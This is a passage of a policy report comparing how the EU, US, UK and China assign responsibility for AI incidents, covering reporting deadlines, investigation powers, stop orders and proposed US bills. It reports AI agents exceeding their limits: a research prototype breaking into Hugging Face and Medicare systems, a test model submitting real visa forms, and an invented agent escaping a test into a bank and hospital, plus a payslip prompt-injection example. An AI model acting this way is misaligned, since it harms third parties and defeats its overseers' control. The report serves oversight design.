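| Services Australia | Confirmed the vulnerability and strengthened its security | Control of its own systems | No authority over OpenAI |
| Australian task force and Signals Directorate | Reviewed the breach, its causes and possible offences | Government authority over its own agencies and systems | Task force can refer a case but cannot prosecute |
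| Australian parliamentary committee | Questioned developers in public | Parliament's power of inquiry | Cannot compel a witness abroad |

### Export controls on Anthropic

In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which the letters from Congress could not have done. But export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and the officials who administer them are not primarily AI safety specialists.

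The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most US export controls on commercial technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the government to require licences for reasons of national security or foreign policy, and exempts these decisions from many of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. The government can therefore act much faster than it could by writing an ordinary safety rule, and an affected company has fewer ways to contest the decision.

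A control on foreign access can also affect domestic customers. American law may treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so a developer that cannot reliably tell which users are foreign citizens may find it safer to withdraw a model from everyone. The effect then resembles a general stop order, but the government does not have to show that the model is unsafe for Americans to use.

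Export controls are most effective against a model that a company is selling or about to sell abroad, so they would have been much less useful in the Hugging Face incident. The model that did most of the damage there was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and restricting foreign customers' access would not have stopped its test. Export controls are also poorly suited to a case like the Medicare breach, which nobody in government knew about until long after it ended.

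The division of expertise makes mistakes more likely. CAISI is in the same department as the export control bureau but cannot order a developer to withdraw a model. A law could require the bureau to obtain CAISI's technical assessment before it restricts a model for safety reasons, or within a few days afterwards in an emergency. The law could also end the restriction on a set date unless the government justified it again. The bureau could still act quickly, but the power would be harder to use against a developer for unrelated reasons.

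### Late detection, missing duties and divided authority

Late detection caused the largest measured delay. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach, and real-time monitoring could have prevented most of that delay. Anthropic's breaches also went unnoticed for months. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring produced warnings, but staff did not recognise how serious they were. A reporting law cannot make a company report something it has not noticed, so a regulator would also need the power to set standards for monitoring and record-keeping.

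The lack of legal duties to report probably comes second. If OpenAI had told Australia within 48 hours of recording the Medicare breach, the government would have learned of it about 27 days earlier. US federal law also did not clearly require the company to report its near misses in May and June. Kwon's testimony suggests that OpenAI waited mainly to be certain of the facts, and a legal deadline that explicitly allowed incomplete reports would have removed that reason for waiting.

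But Services Australia's own record shows the risk of relying on legal duties alone. The agency must report serious breaches of personal data to the national privacy regulator. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the 165 breaches the agency reported between the 2018–19 and 2024–25 financial years. In 117 cases (71%), the agency reported the breach 50 days or more after learning of it. OpenAI, which had no comparable duty, took 29 days.

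The comparison is rough because those breaches involved personal data and may have taken longer to assess. It still suggests that a duty to report needs a fixed deadline and an authority that checks whether organisations meet it. One possible reason Services Australia's delays persisted is that regulators tend to penalise public operators less, as the earlier evidence suggests.

Divided authority affected the quality of these responses more than their speed. It added at most nine days in Australia. In the United States, Hugging Face told law enforcement within five days of the first break-in, so the number of agencies did not prevent early notice. However, no public body was clearly responsible for obtaining OpenAI's logs, choosing which months to examine and publishing the findings. Several legislators asked for parts of that work, while OpenAI set the limits of the only independent technical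 review it had commissioned from METR and Redwood.

A single AI regulator with no more power than a member of Congress would not have solved this problem, because it would have received the same published reports that OpenAI sent to Casar. An existing agency could have done better with the authority to seize the logs and enough engineers to read them, even if other agencies kept their separate responsibilities.

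## How laws in force divide responsibility for AI incidents

An agency can demand a developer's logs only if a law lets it. In the European Union, one office holds most of that power over frontier models, while the United States, Britain and China spread it across many bodies, most of them older than frontier AI. The table shows who held each of the seven functions in late 2026. It records what the law allows, and a regulator can hold a power for years without using it. (Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale comply with EU law.)

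| Function | European Union | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | AI Office for the most capable general-purpose models; market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems | State agencies under state AI laws; federal agencies only under older laws | Sector regulators, from the firms they supervise | Internet regulator and police; sector departments for critical infrastructure |
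| Triage | Each recipient, for its own reports | No permanent body | No designated body | Internet regulator, on a four-level scale |
| Investigate | AI Office; market surveillance authorities | FBI, Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Sector regulators; police | Internet regulator, police and industry ministry |
| Order a stop | Commission, for a model; market surveillance authorities, for a high-risk system | Commerce Department, through export controls; courts | Sector regulators, for use by their own firms | Internet regulator and other ministries, for a service open to the public |
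| Punish | Commission; national authorities | Courts and agencies, mostly under general laws | Sector regulators; courts | Internet regulator, police and other ministries |
| Publish lessons | AI Office, at its discretion | California's emergency office, yearly from 2027; CAISI, through guidance | AI Security Institute, from its own tests | Internet regulator, at its discretion |
| Change the rules | Commission on details; Parliament and Council on the rest | Congress and state legislatures | Parliament; sector regulators within their remits | Internet regulator, often jointly with other ministries |

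Only the EU has a single body that receives reports specifically about frontier models and can directly require a model's withdrawal. American officials made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, but they had to use an export law.

### The European Union

The AI Act divides responsibility by type of product. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities check high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess loans. The Commission can order the recall of a general-purpose model and can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

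The provider of a high-risk system normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 if someone died, and 2 if the incident was widespread or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk reports to the AI Office "without undue delay", with no fixed deadline in days.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a company can never breach a duty with no stated deadline. This is slightly overstated, because the Commission could still call a three-month delay undue, though it would have to argue each case. The Commission's code sets deadlines, but only for the developers that signed it.

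The code covers near misses in a limited way. According to Schwab and colleagues, the developer first judges whether the event has materially undermined its case that the model is acceptably safe. If it has, the AI Office will most likely learn of it through an update to the developer's safety documents rather than an incident report. This rule relies on the same kind of judgement that OpenAI's staff got wrong when they assessed the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

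In 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act so that some companies now report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of national authorities. The deadlines did not change. Broadly, these are companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, or that run AI inside a very large online platform or search engine.

Suppose a developer sells a recruitment assistant built on its own model, and the assistant wrongly rejects disabled applicants in five countries. The developer would have reported to five authorities under the original Act, but under the amended Act it reports to the AI Office. The AI Office also supervises the underlying model and is much more likely to notice that the five cases share a cause.

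But this describes how the law is designed more than how it now operates. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the same amendments postponed the obligations on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, the duty to report incidents with such systems has little practical effect.

Many AI agents will fall outside the high-risk category even after those dates, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. An agent that made similar mistakes with a company's purchasing budget could lose millions without triggering the reporting duty for high-risk systems. The developer of the underlying model might still have to report the loss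 but may never learn of it.

### One fault in a European bank

Suppose a European bank adapts an American developer's frontier model to assess loan applications. The developer issues an update that makes the model more likely to follow instructions hidden in documents. An applicant hides instructions in a payslip, and the bank's tool approves his loan and shows him other customers' records. The bank discovers this at 9 am on a Monday.

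The bank's financial supervisor should hear first. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank becomes aware of a major leak at 9 am on Monday, it must notify the supervisor by 9 am on Tuesday. EU privacy law gives the bank 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, so that notice is due by 9 am on Thursday. The bank will probably also call the police.

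The AI Act adds nothing to the bank's duties for now, because obligations for high-risk systems such as loan assessment tools start in December 2027. Even then, it will add fairly little. The Act normally makes the financial supervisor the market surveillance authority for a bank's own high-risk systems, so the bank will deal with a regulator it already knows. A company with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws has to send an extra AI report only when the incident infringes fundamental rights.

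The developer must report to the AI Office only if it knows about the incident and the incident is serious enough. Whether the bank tells the developer may depend on their contract, and a developer in California may not consider one leak at one bank serious. The supervisor can make the bank switch off its tool but cannot make the developer withdraw the update. The AI Office can order the withdrawal, but nobody is clearly obliged to tell it about the leak.

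Under the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the office must respond within 30 days. That may be quick enough for a dispute about one bank's lending, but it is much too slow if the same model update is exposing hospital patients' records.

Schwab and colleagues found that this weakness is general. Every reporting duty in their study requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and no law creates a body whose job is to combine the reports. The financial rules are better because they require each firm to group its own related incidents and look for a common cause. Still, a hundred banks could each find the same faulty model without knowing about the others. A financial supervisor that compared their reports would see the pattern,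 though only among banks. Sending the AI Office a copy of any report that names a general-purpose model as the suspected cause would let it look for the same pattern in other industries, with little extra work.

### The United States

US federal law contains no general duty to report AI incidents. The nearest thing to a federal plan for frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text, which gives the main roles to three bodies:

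- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate their search for software vulnerabilities and distribute the repairs.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding security instructions for civilian federal systems and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

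Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days and that the industry lobbied against them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, said the order should apply only to models that are a clear step up in cyber capability. A developer could therefore release an ordinary new version without government tests, even if a flaw made it harder to control.

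The order treats a model mainly as a tool that attackers or defenders might use. It designates no one to receive a report that an agent has escaped from its developer's own test. The clearinghouse would want to know which software flaw the agent had exploited, but it has no authority to investigate why the agent searched for one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

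The order gives CAISI, the government's civilian evaluator of AI models, hardly any authority of its own. The agencies in charge must consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the standards institute that houses CAISI, but the NSA's director makes the key decision. The NSA probably understands cyberattacks better than any other agency. But classified results are hard to share with a hospital regulator or a state emergency office, so putting the tests at the NSA makes sector regulators less likely to learn what the government knows about a model.

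**Prosecutors.** The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. This should stop two offices from unknowingly pursuing the same developer. The task force's founding memorandum focuses on foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A developer whose agent breaks into a website without being told to does not easily fit any of these categories.

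On 29 September, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with the White House. It provides for internal and external reviews of their work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a regulator could not take a company to court merely for breaking it.

Five days later, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and federal documents now use it for AI in general. Clayton previously enforced rules against powerful companies as chair of the US securities regulator and as chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has no background in the technology industry, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms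 national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026).

An incident tested the new arrangement almost at once. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had found and submitted a real form on the US State Department's website after it couldn't load a practice copy. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

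Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The task force then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, in charge of designing the reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

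This "must" probably has no legal force, because a White House task force can't create a general duty to report without a law behind it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* says that the task force is still considering mandatory reporting. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says that its charter calls for improvements under existing authorities. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

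The Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, might be enough to support a limited reporting duty. In 2023, President Biden used it to require developers to share the results of their safety tests, but President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. A new reporting rule under the act might survive in court if it concerned national security, but its legal basis would be weaker for incidents such as an AI agent wronging a bank's customers.

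Developers may comply anyway, because the government buys their products and can restrict their exports. Clayton said the task force had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. Such instructions can work quickly with a company that wants good relations with the White House. But they leave outsiders with no published standard for judging whether a company reported on time or whether officials treated two companies alike.

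The task force has a similar conflict of interest to the old Atomic Energy Commission. Clayton describes it as the "cop on the beat", but its first purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, and he has said "the risk of not being first is high". Its members also include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating the largest developers while the task force seeks candid conversations with them. The task force could reduce this problem by keeping what developers tell it in confidence out of the FTC's investigation, but it would then have to decide what to do when a developer disclosed unlawful conduct.

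On 16 October, the standards institute, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while companies train or test agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives CAISI's name then as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The practices include running drills, keeping a channel for reports from outsiders and building a way to stop an agent quickly. The agencies also tell companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes.

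The document defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. The definition doesn't require injury, so the visa applications would probably count. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This is a much better definition than California's for learning from incidents early, but nobody is required to follow it.

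"Uninstructed" excludes anything that an attacker told the agent to do. In the bank example, the applicant's hidden text was an instruction, so the leak would not be a control incident, even though the developer's update had made the model easier to fool. An ordinary cybersecurity report might still cover it. The distinction makes sense for researchers who want to know why agents disobey, but it complicates incident reporting because a company has to establish whether an attacker was involved before it can classify the incident.

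In the United States, the binding duties come from state laws, which bills in Congress could displace. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by the same threshold, 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares their requirements.

In California, developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a report within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. Illinois also requires a report to the state within 72 hours. California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for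 repeat violations.

A developer that discovers an incident at noon on Monday, 1 February 2027 would have to report it to New York by noon on Thursday and to California by 16 February. It will presumably write one report for New York and send nearly the same text to the others. Because the states copied each other's definitions, reporting to three recipients takes only slightly more work than reporting to one. The choice of recipient may matter more than the deadline. An emergency office knows how to coordinate a response, while a financial regulator has long experience examining companies' records.

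Because the three states share definitions, their laws also have the same gaps, and a duty in one state cannot serve as a backup for another when none of the laws covers an incident. The visa applications episode probably falls outside all three laws, since nobody was hurt and the model apparently did not deceive Anthropic.

Illinois goes further than the others by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep current ownership and business information on file with the state. Hugging Face did not know for several days in July whose model had attacked it. A register of companies would have given the police a list of developers to call, though it would not have identified OpenAI as the model's developer.

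### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI law, so each regulator applies its existing powers to AI in its own field. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks' conduct, Ofcom regulates online platforms, and the Information Commissioner's Office protects personal data. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, only 12 of them binding. All 12 are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

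Sector regulators can act against the company that used a model, but generally not against the company that built it. British financial law makes named senior managers answerable for what goes wrong in their part of a firm, but those managers may not know how a supplier's model can fail. Reed and colleagues point out that some risks arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact.

Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but give developers and other suppliers a share that reflects their knowledge and control. That is fairer than punishing a manager for a fault nobody could have shown her, but it would require regulators to reach suppliers they do not currently supervise. In finance, a 2023 law partly allows this by letting the Treasury designate a technology supplier as critical, which puts its services to banks under the financial regulators' oversight.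 The law could cover a frontier model that many banks depend on, but not an agent that escapes from its developer's laboratory.

The AI Security Institute, a government body, has the technical knowledge that most sector regulators lack. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and checks how well their safeguards work. However, it has no statutory mandate, tests only the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot require developers to change them.

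In July 2026, the institute reported 19 events, across 10 runs of its own tests, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute deserves credit for publishing this, but no British law makes another body responsible for AI incidents in general, so the institute largely decided for itself what to tell the public.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. The recommendation does not bind the government. Nobody is now clearly responsible for acting on the institute's findings, and a single regulator could do so. Its value would depend on its powers over foreign companies because, by published estimates of computation, Britain hosts no developer of models above the 10^26 threshold. A single regulator that could supervise only British users of American models would have the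 same main weakness as the sector regulators and know less about each sector.

### China

China has no comprehensive AI law either. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, usually takes the lead. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission, which gives it more influence over ministries than its position in the government alone would. It shares authority with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees technology companies, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

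Seven bodies jointly issued China's rules on generative AI services in 2023. Officials can inspect a service, require its provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and order the provider to suspend the service. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

These rules apply only to services for the public in China, and exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. OpenAI never released its research prototype outside the company, so a Chinese counterpart would have been exempt even while its agents were breaking into other organisations' systems.

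Duties to report cyber incidents are broader and have much shorter deadlines. Since November 2025, most companies have had to report serious incidents to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the department that oversees their sector. The duty to report begins at the second-lowest of four severity levels. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

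A four-hour deadline allows only a basic first report, so the rules require a fuller account within 30 days of the company finishing its response. Officials may reduce or waive a penalty if the company had taken reasonable precautions, reported as required and limited the damage. A company that hides an incident and makes the harm worse faces a heavier penalty. The rules thus combine punishment with an incentive to report, as American aviation does through separate bodies.

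The industry ministry has its own channel for software flaws. The maker of a network product must report a vulnerability to the ministry within two days, and the ministry passes the information to the police ministry's information centre and the national computer emergency team. This keeps the information from staying within one ministry, but it also gives the security services early knowledge of flaws they could exploit.

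China's cyber rules, like Western ones, cover damage to a company's own networks and data. If a developer's agent attacked someone else's computers without harming the developer's own, the victim would have to report the attack, but the developer might not have to. The victim's report would contain little information about the model, as happened when Hugging Face called the police. China's authorities could probably get the developer's records quickly once they knew which developer to ask, but the rules do not ensure that they would find out.

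### Evaluation bodies without enforcement powers

Britain's split between an institute that tests models and regulators that can punish firms is common. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya but not the US or China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.

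The study found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. It also recorded an absence whenever a complete search of a jurisdiction found nothing in one of the four areas, and outside experts were asked to check the results. Recording absences makes the study more useful than an ordinary list of AI policies, where a country that has no rule looks the same as one that nobody examined.

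Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, including just 6 of the 136 on evaluation. Two of those six, in the EU and South Korea, require companies to evaluate the models they build. Eleven jurisdictions, including Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, have a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

The study also lists 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, nearly four in five of which existed before they acquired that role. About 48% of the 144 have full enforcement powers. Governments created 31 of the bodies specifically for AI, and only 4 of those have full enforcement powers, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill. That works out to about 13% of the new bodies, compared with about 58% of the older ones.

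Separating evaluation from enforcement can work if a regulator can act on the evaluator's findings. America's air accident investigators cannot give orders, but the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft that they find dangerous. If Britain's AI Security Institute, which also cannot give orders, finds a model dangerous, no regulator has a comparable power over the developer.

A law could make testing compulsory and require a named regulator to respond to the institute's findings within a fixed time. The institute could then remain an adviser, and developers would know which regulator had to decide. Giving the institute power to fine developers instead might be the wrong solution, because companies that now submit models voluntarily might stop.

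The gaps are wider for incident reporting. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions impose no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Only three of the 27 provisions on reporting combine a deadline with a penalty, two of them in EU law and one in rules for Brazil's courts. Outside the EU, no developer or other provider of AI has a binding duty to report. No jurisdiction in the study imposes a binding duty to report near misses.

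South Korea's general AI law places obligations on developers but does not require anyone to report serious incidents. Only voluntary guidelines for financial companies cover such reports, and they say a company should tell its supervisor immediately when an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has happened or may happen. Korea therefore asks banks for earlier warnings than the EU does, but has no penalty for failing to give them. When the study closed, the government was consulting on a rule for operators of the most capable models that might close part of the gap.

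India has chosen not to attach penalties to a planned national database of AI incidents, so that companies will be willing to contribute. NASA's incident reporting scheme for pilots follows the same reasoning. The approach may not work as well for AI developers, because their customers and investors can punish them even if the government promises not to.

The study's definitions and categories come partly from the AI Act, so its comparison favours the EU to some extent. The study also excludes national security laws, which may contain some governments' strongest powers over AI. The choice of definitions has less effect on the finding about evaluation bodies, since whether an institute can issue an order doesn't depend much on how researchers define general-purpose AI. Excluding security laws is a more serious problem for that finding, because an institute with no powers of its own might still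 be able to call on a security agency that has them.

Whether a rule is legally binding can also be a poor guide to what companies do. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Both examples concern companies that need something from the government, such as a contract or a licence. A frontier developer in California needs much less from either government, so guidance that works on a local bank may have little effect on it. Conversely, a binding power may have little effect in the EU, where the Commission has been able to recall a frontier model only since August 2026 and could find it politically difficult to do so against an American company.

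## Proposed US designs, tested on one incident

During 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to fill the gaps in federal law on AI incidents, but none had become law by early December. Four of the proposals offer three choices of who should be in charge. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, relies on a new official in the Department of Commerce. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote it with Representative Jay Obernolte, outlined a stronger version in November that would keep the same office. Senator Mark Warner would divide the work among existing agencies, while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new agency.

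This section compares the designs using an invented incident. At 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027, an AI agent escapes from an internal test at a California developer and enters the computers of a bank and a hospital, both in New York. It reads the bank's customer records. At the hospital it changes settings, which locks staff out of medication records for six hours, but nobody is hurt. The bank notices nothing, and the hospital assumes it has an ordinary computer fault.

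The developer discovers the break-ins five days later, at 9 am on Saturday, and stops the test. In mid-February, its staff dismissed an alert that the same model had reached the internet without permission. The developer earns $20 billion a year and has never released this model, but its engineers still use a closely related version to write software. This section assumes that each proposal is in force as law and that the responsible agency has written its rules.

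Existing rules would not help much at this point. A US bank must tell its federal supervisor about a serious computer incident within 36 hours, and a hospital has up to 60 days to tell the federal health department about a large breach of patient records. Both deadlines start only when the victim recognises what has happened.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places more duties on richer developers. Those with over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in the past three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. Developers with over $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of spending must also retain an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private assessor. A company that spent $20 billion but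 earned only $4 billion would not need one, although its models could be just as dangerous.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive incident reports. The bill's definition of an incident is better than California's because it includes the theft of model weights and the loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. A developer has 72 hours to report once it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In the invented case, the report is due at 9 am on Tuesday 9 March, eight days after the break-ins.

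However, the bill does not define "loss of control". The developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could switch off as soon as it checked. If the agent could still interfere with the hospital's records, the developer would also have to call a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, by Sunday morning. It could call any agency with jurisdiction, such as the FBI or the local police.

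State attorneys general who have asked to receive incident reports would get this one too. The bill does not require the developer to tell the bank, the hospital or their regulators. The under secretary must limit access to the reports to "personnel with a specific need to know", and it is unclear whether this allows her to send a copy to a bank supervisor. A narrower bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran expressly permits sharing with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The FRONTIER Act needs a similar clause that includes sector regulators. Without it, Commerce could know the cause of the incident while the hospital was still looking for a faulty server.

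**The investigation.** The bill lets the under secretary order an extra assessment after an incident but gives her no general power to demand a developer's logs. The verifier who carries out the assessment has access to the developer's records, systems and staff, and the under secretary can then ask for the verifier's report and supporting material. The bill sets no deadline for this assessment and does not require a new verifier, so the company that approved the developer's safety practices a few months earlier could carry it out.

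That company would have a stake in the answer. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the verifier good reason to be careful before an incident, but also a reason to find afterwards that the safeguards were adequate. The under secretary should therefore choose a different verifier to investigate.

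The bill does make it harder to pressure verifiers in some ways. Verifiers must send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes first. Reports are due at least every six months and must cover models that the developer uses only internally. In Ball's proposal for private oversight, developers volunteer in return for protection from some lawsuits. The bill instead makes participation mandatory for the largest developers and gives legal protection to the verifiers, except in cases of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

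The standard the verifiers apply is more troubling, because it accepts a developer's safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh the value of benefits such as faster drug research against a small chance of mass death, and a model with large enough benefits could pass despite a risk that most people would refuse. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

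**The power to stop a model.** The Secretary of Commerce, not the under secretary, may issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A six-hour lockout at one hospital falls far below this threshold, so the Secretary would need evidence that the related version could soon cause much greater harm, perhaps by disabling many hospitals at once.

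If the Secretary had it, he could act quickly. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and he can skip advance notice to the developer if there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all their time, he has five days left to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and which he can renew on fresh findings. No court may review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds.

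These rules address many of the concerns about slow litigation. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model. But if the escaped agent was a modified version and the engineers use the original, the Secretary would have to name both, and would therefore need to know that both existed.

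**Exclusive authority.** The bill makes these orders the only means by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could sue to block any other restriction on that ground. This would prevent a repeat of the June export controls if the government justified them mainly by such a risk. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned the legal basis for those controls, and that a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of June.

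Under the clause, however, an official who thinks a model endangers one bank can use her ordinary legal powers, but if she thinks it could cause a billion-dollar loss, she may have to leave the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The clause might even stop a bank supervisor from telling every bank to drop a model because of the risk of such a loss, since this would limit the developer's sales. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that sector regulators may still give orders to the firms they supervise.

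**Fines.** The bill sets no penalty for the break-ins themselves. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who receives the reports, could sue if the developer reported late or broke its own safety framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per day of violation, so a developer that reported a week late could owe $7 million, or about three hours' revenue. Defying an emergency order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully faces up to 10 years in prison.

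### Trahan's November revision

The July bill moved slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to amend and vote on it in September, and he wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Trahan published a section-by-section outline of a new version. The new version would add near misses to incident reporting, allow the government to issue corrective orders, and require Senate confirmation for the head of the new office.

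The outline would also keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted a week later that no bill text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

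Reporting near misses could make the largest difference in the invented case. If the mid-February alert counted as a near miss, the government might have heard of the problem two weeks before the agent reached the bank. Whether it counted would depend on the definition: a rule covering any unauthorised internet access during a test would include the alert, but a rule that let the developer judge whether the event was serious would probably miss it, because the developer's staff had already decided that it wasn't.

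A corrective order could then require the developer to isolate its tests properly while its engineers kept working. This would suit the case much better than a suspension, provided that the government could issue the order without first finding an imminent catastrophic risk. If the final text kept the requirement for such a finding, the government couldn't use the new power in less serious cases that call for a smaller remedy.

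Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. The related version in the example writes software, so these duties might also apply to it, depending on how much of that software goes into the next model.

Even if stronger state laws stayed in force, California and New York would be entitled to a report on this incident only if the agent had also deceived its developer, since nobody was hurt. The two laws would still matter through the penalties they impose and New York's register of developers.

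### Senator Warner's bill

Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), mainly concerns testing models before release. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, inside the government's standards institute, would decide how to identify models with dangerous capabilities and would recommend good practice. The institute, the Secretary of Commerce, the cybersecurity agency, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose members. The Secretary of Commerce would also add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers.

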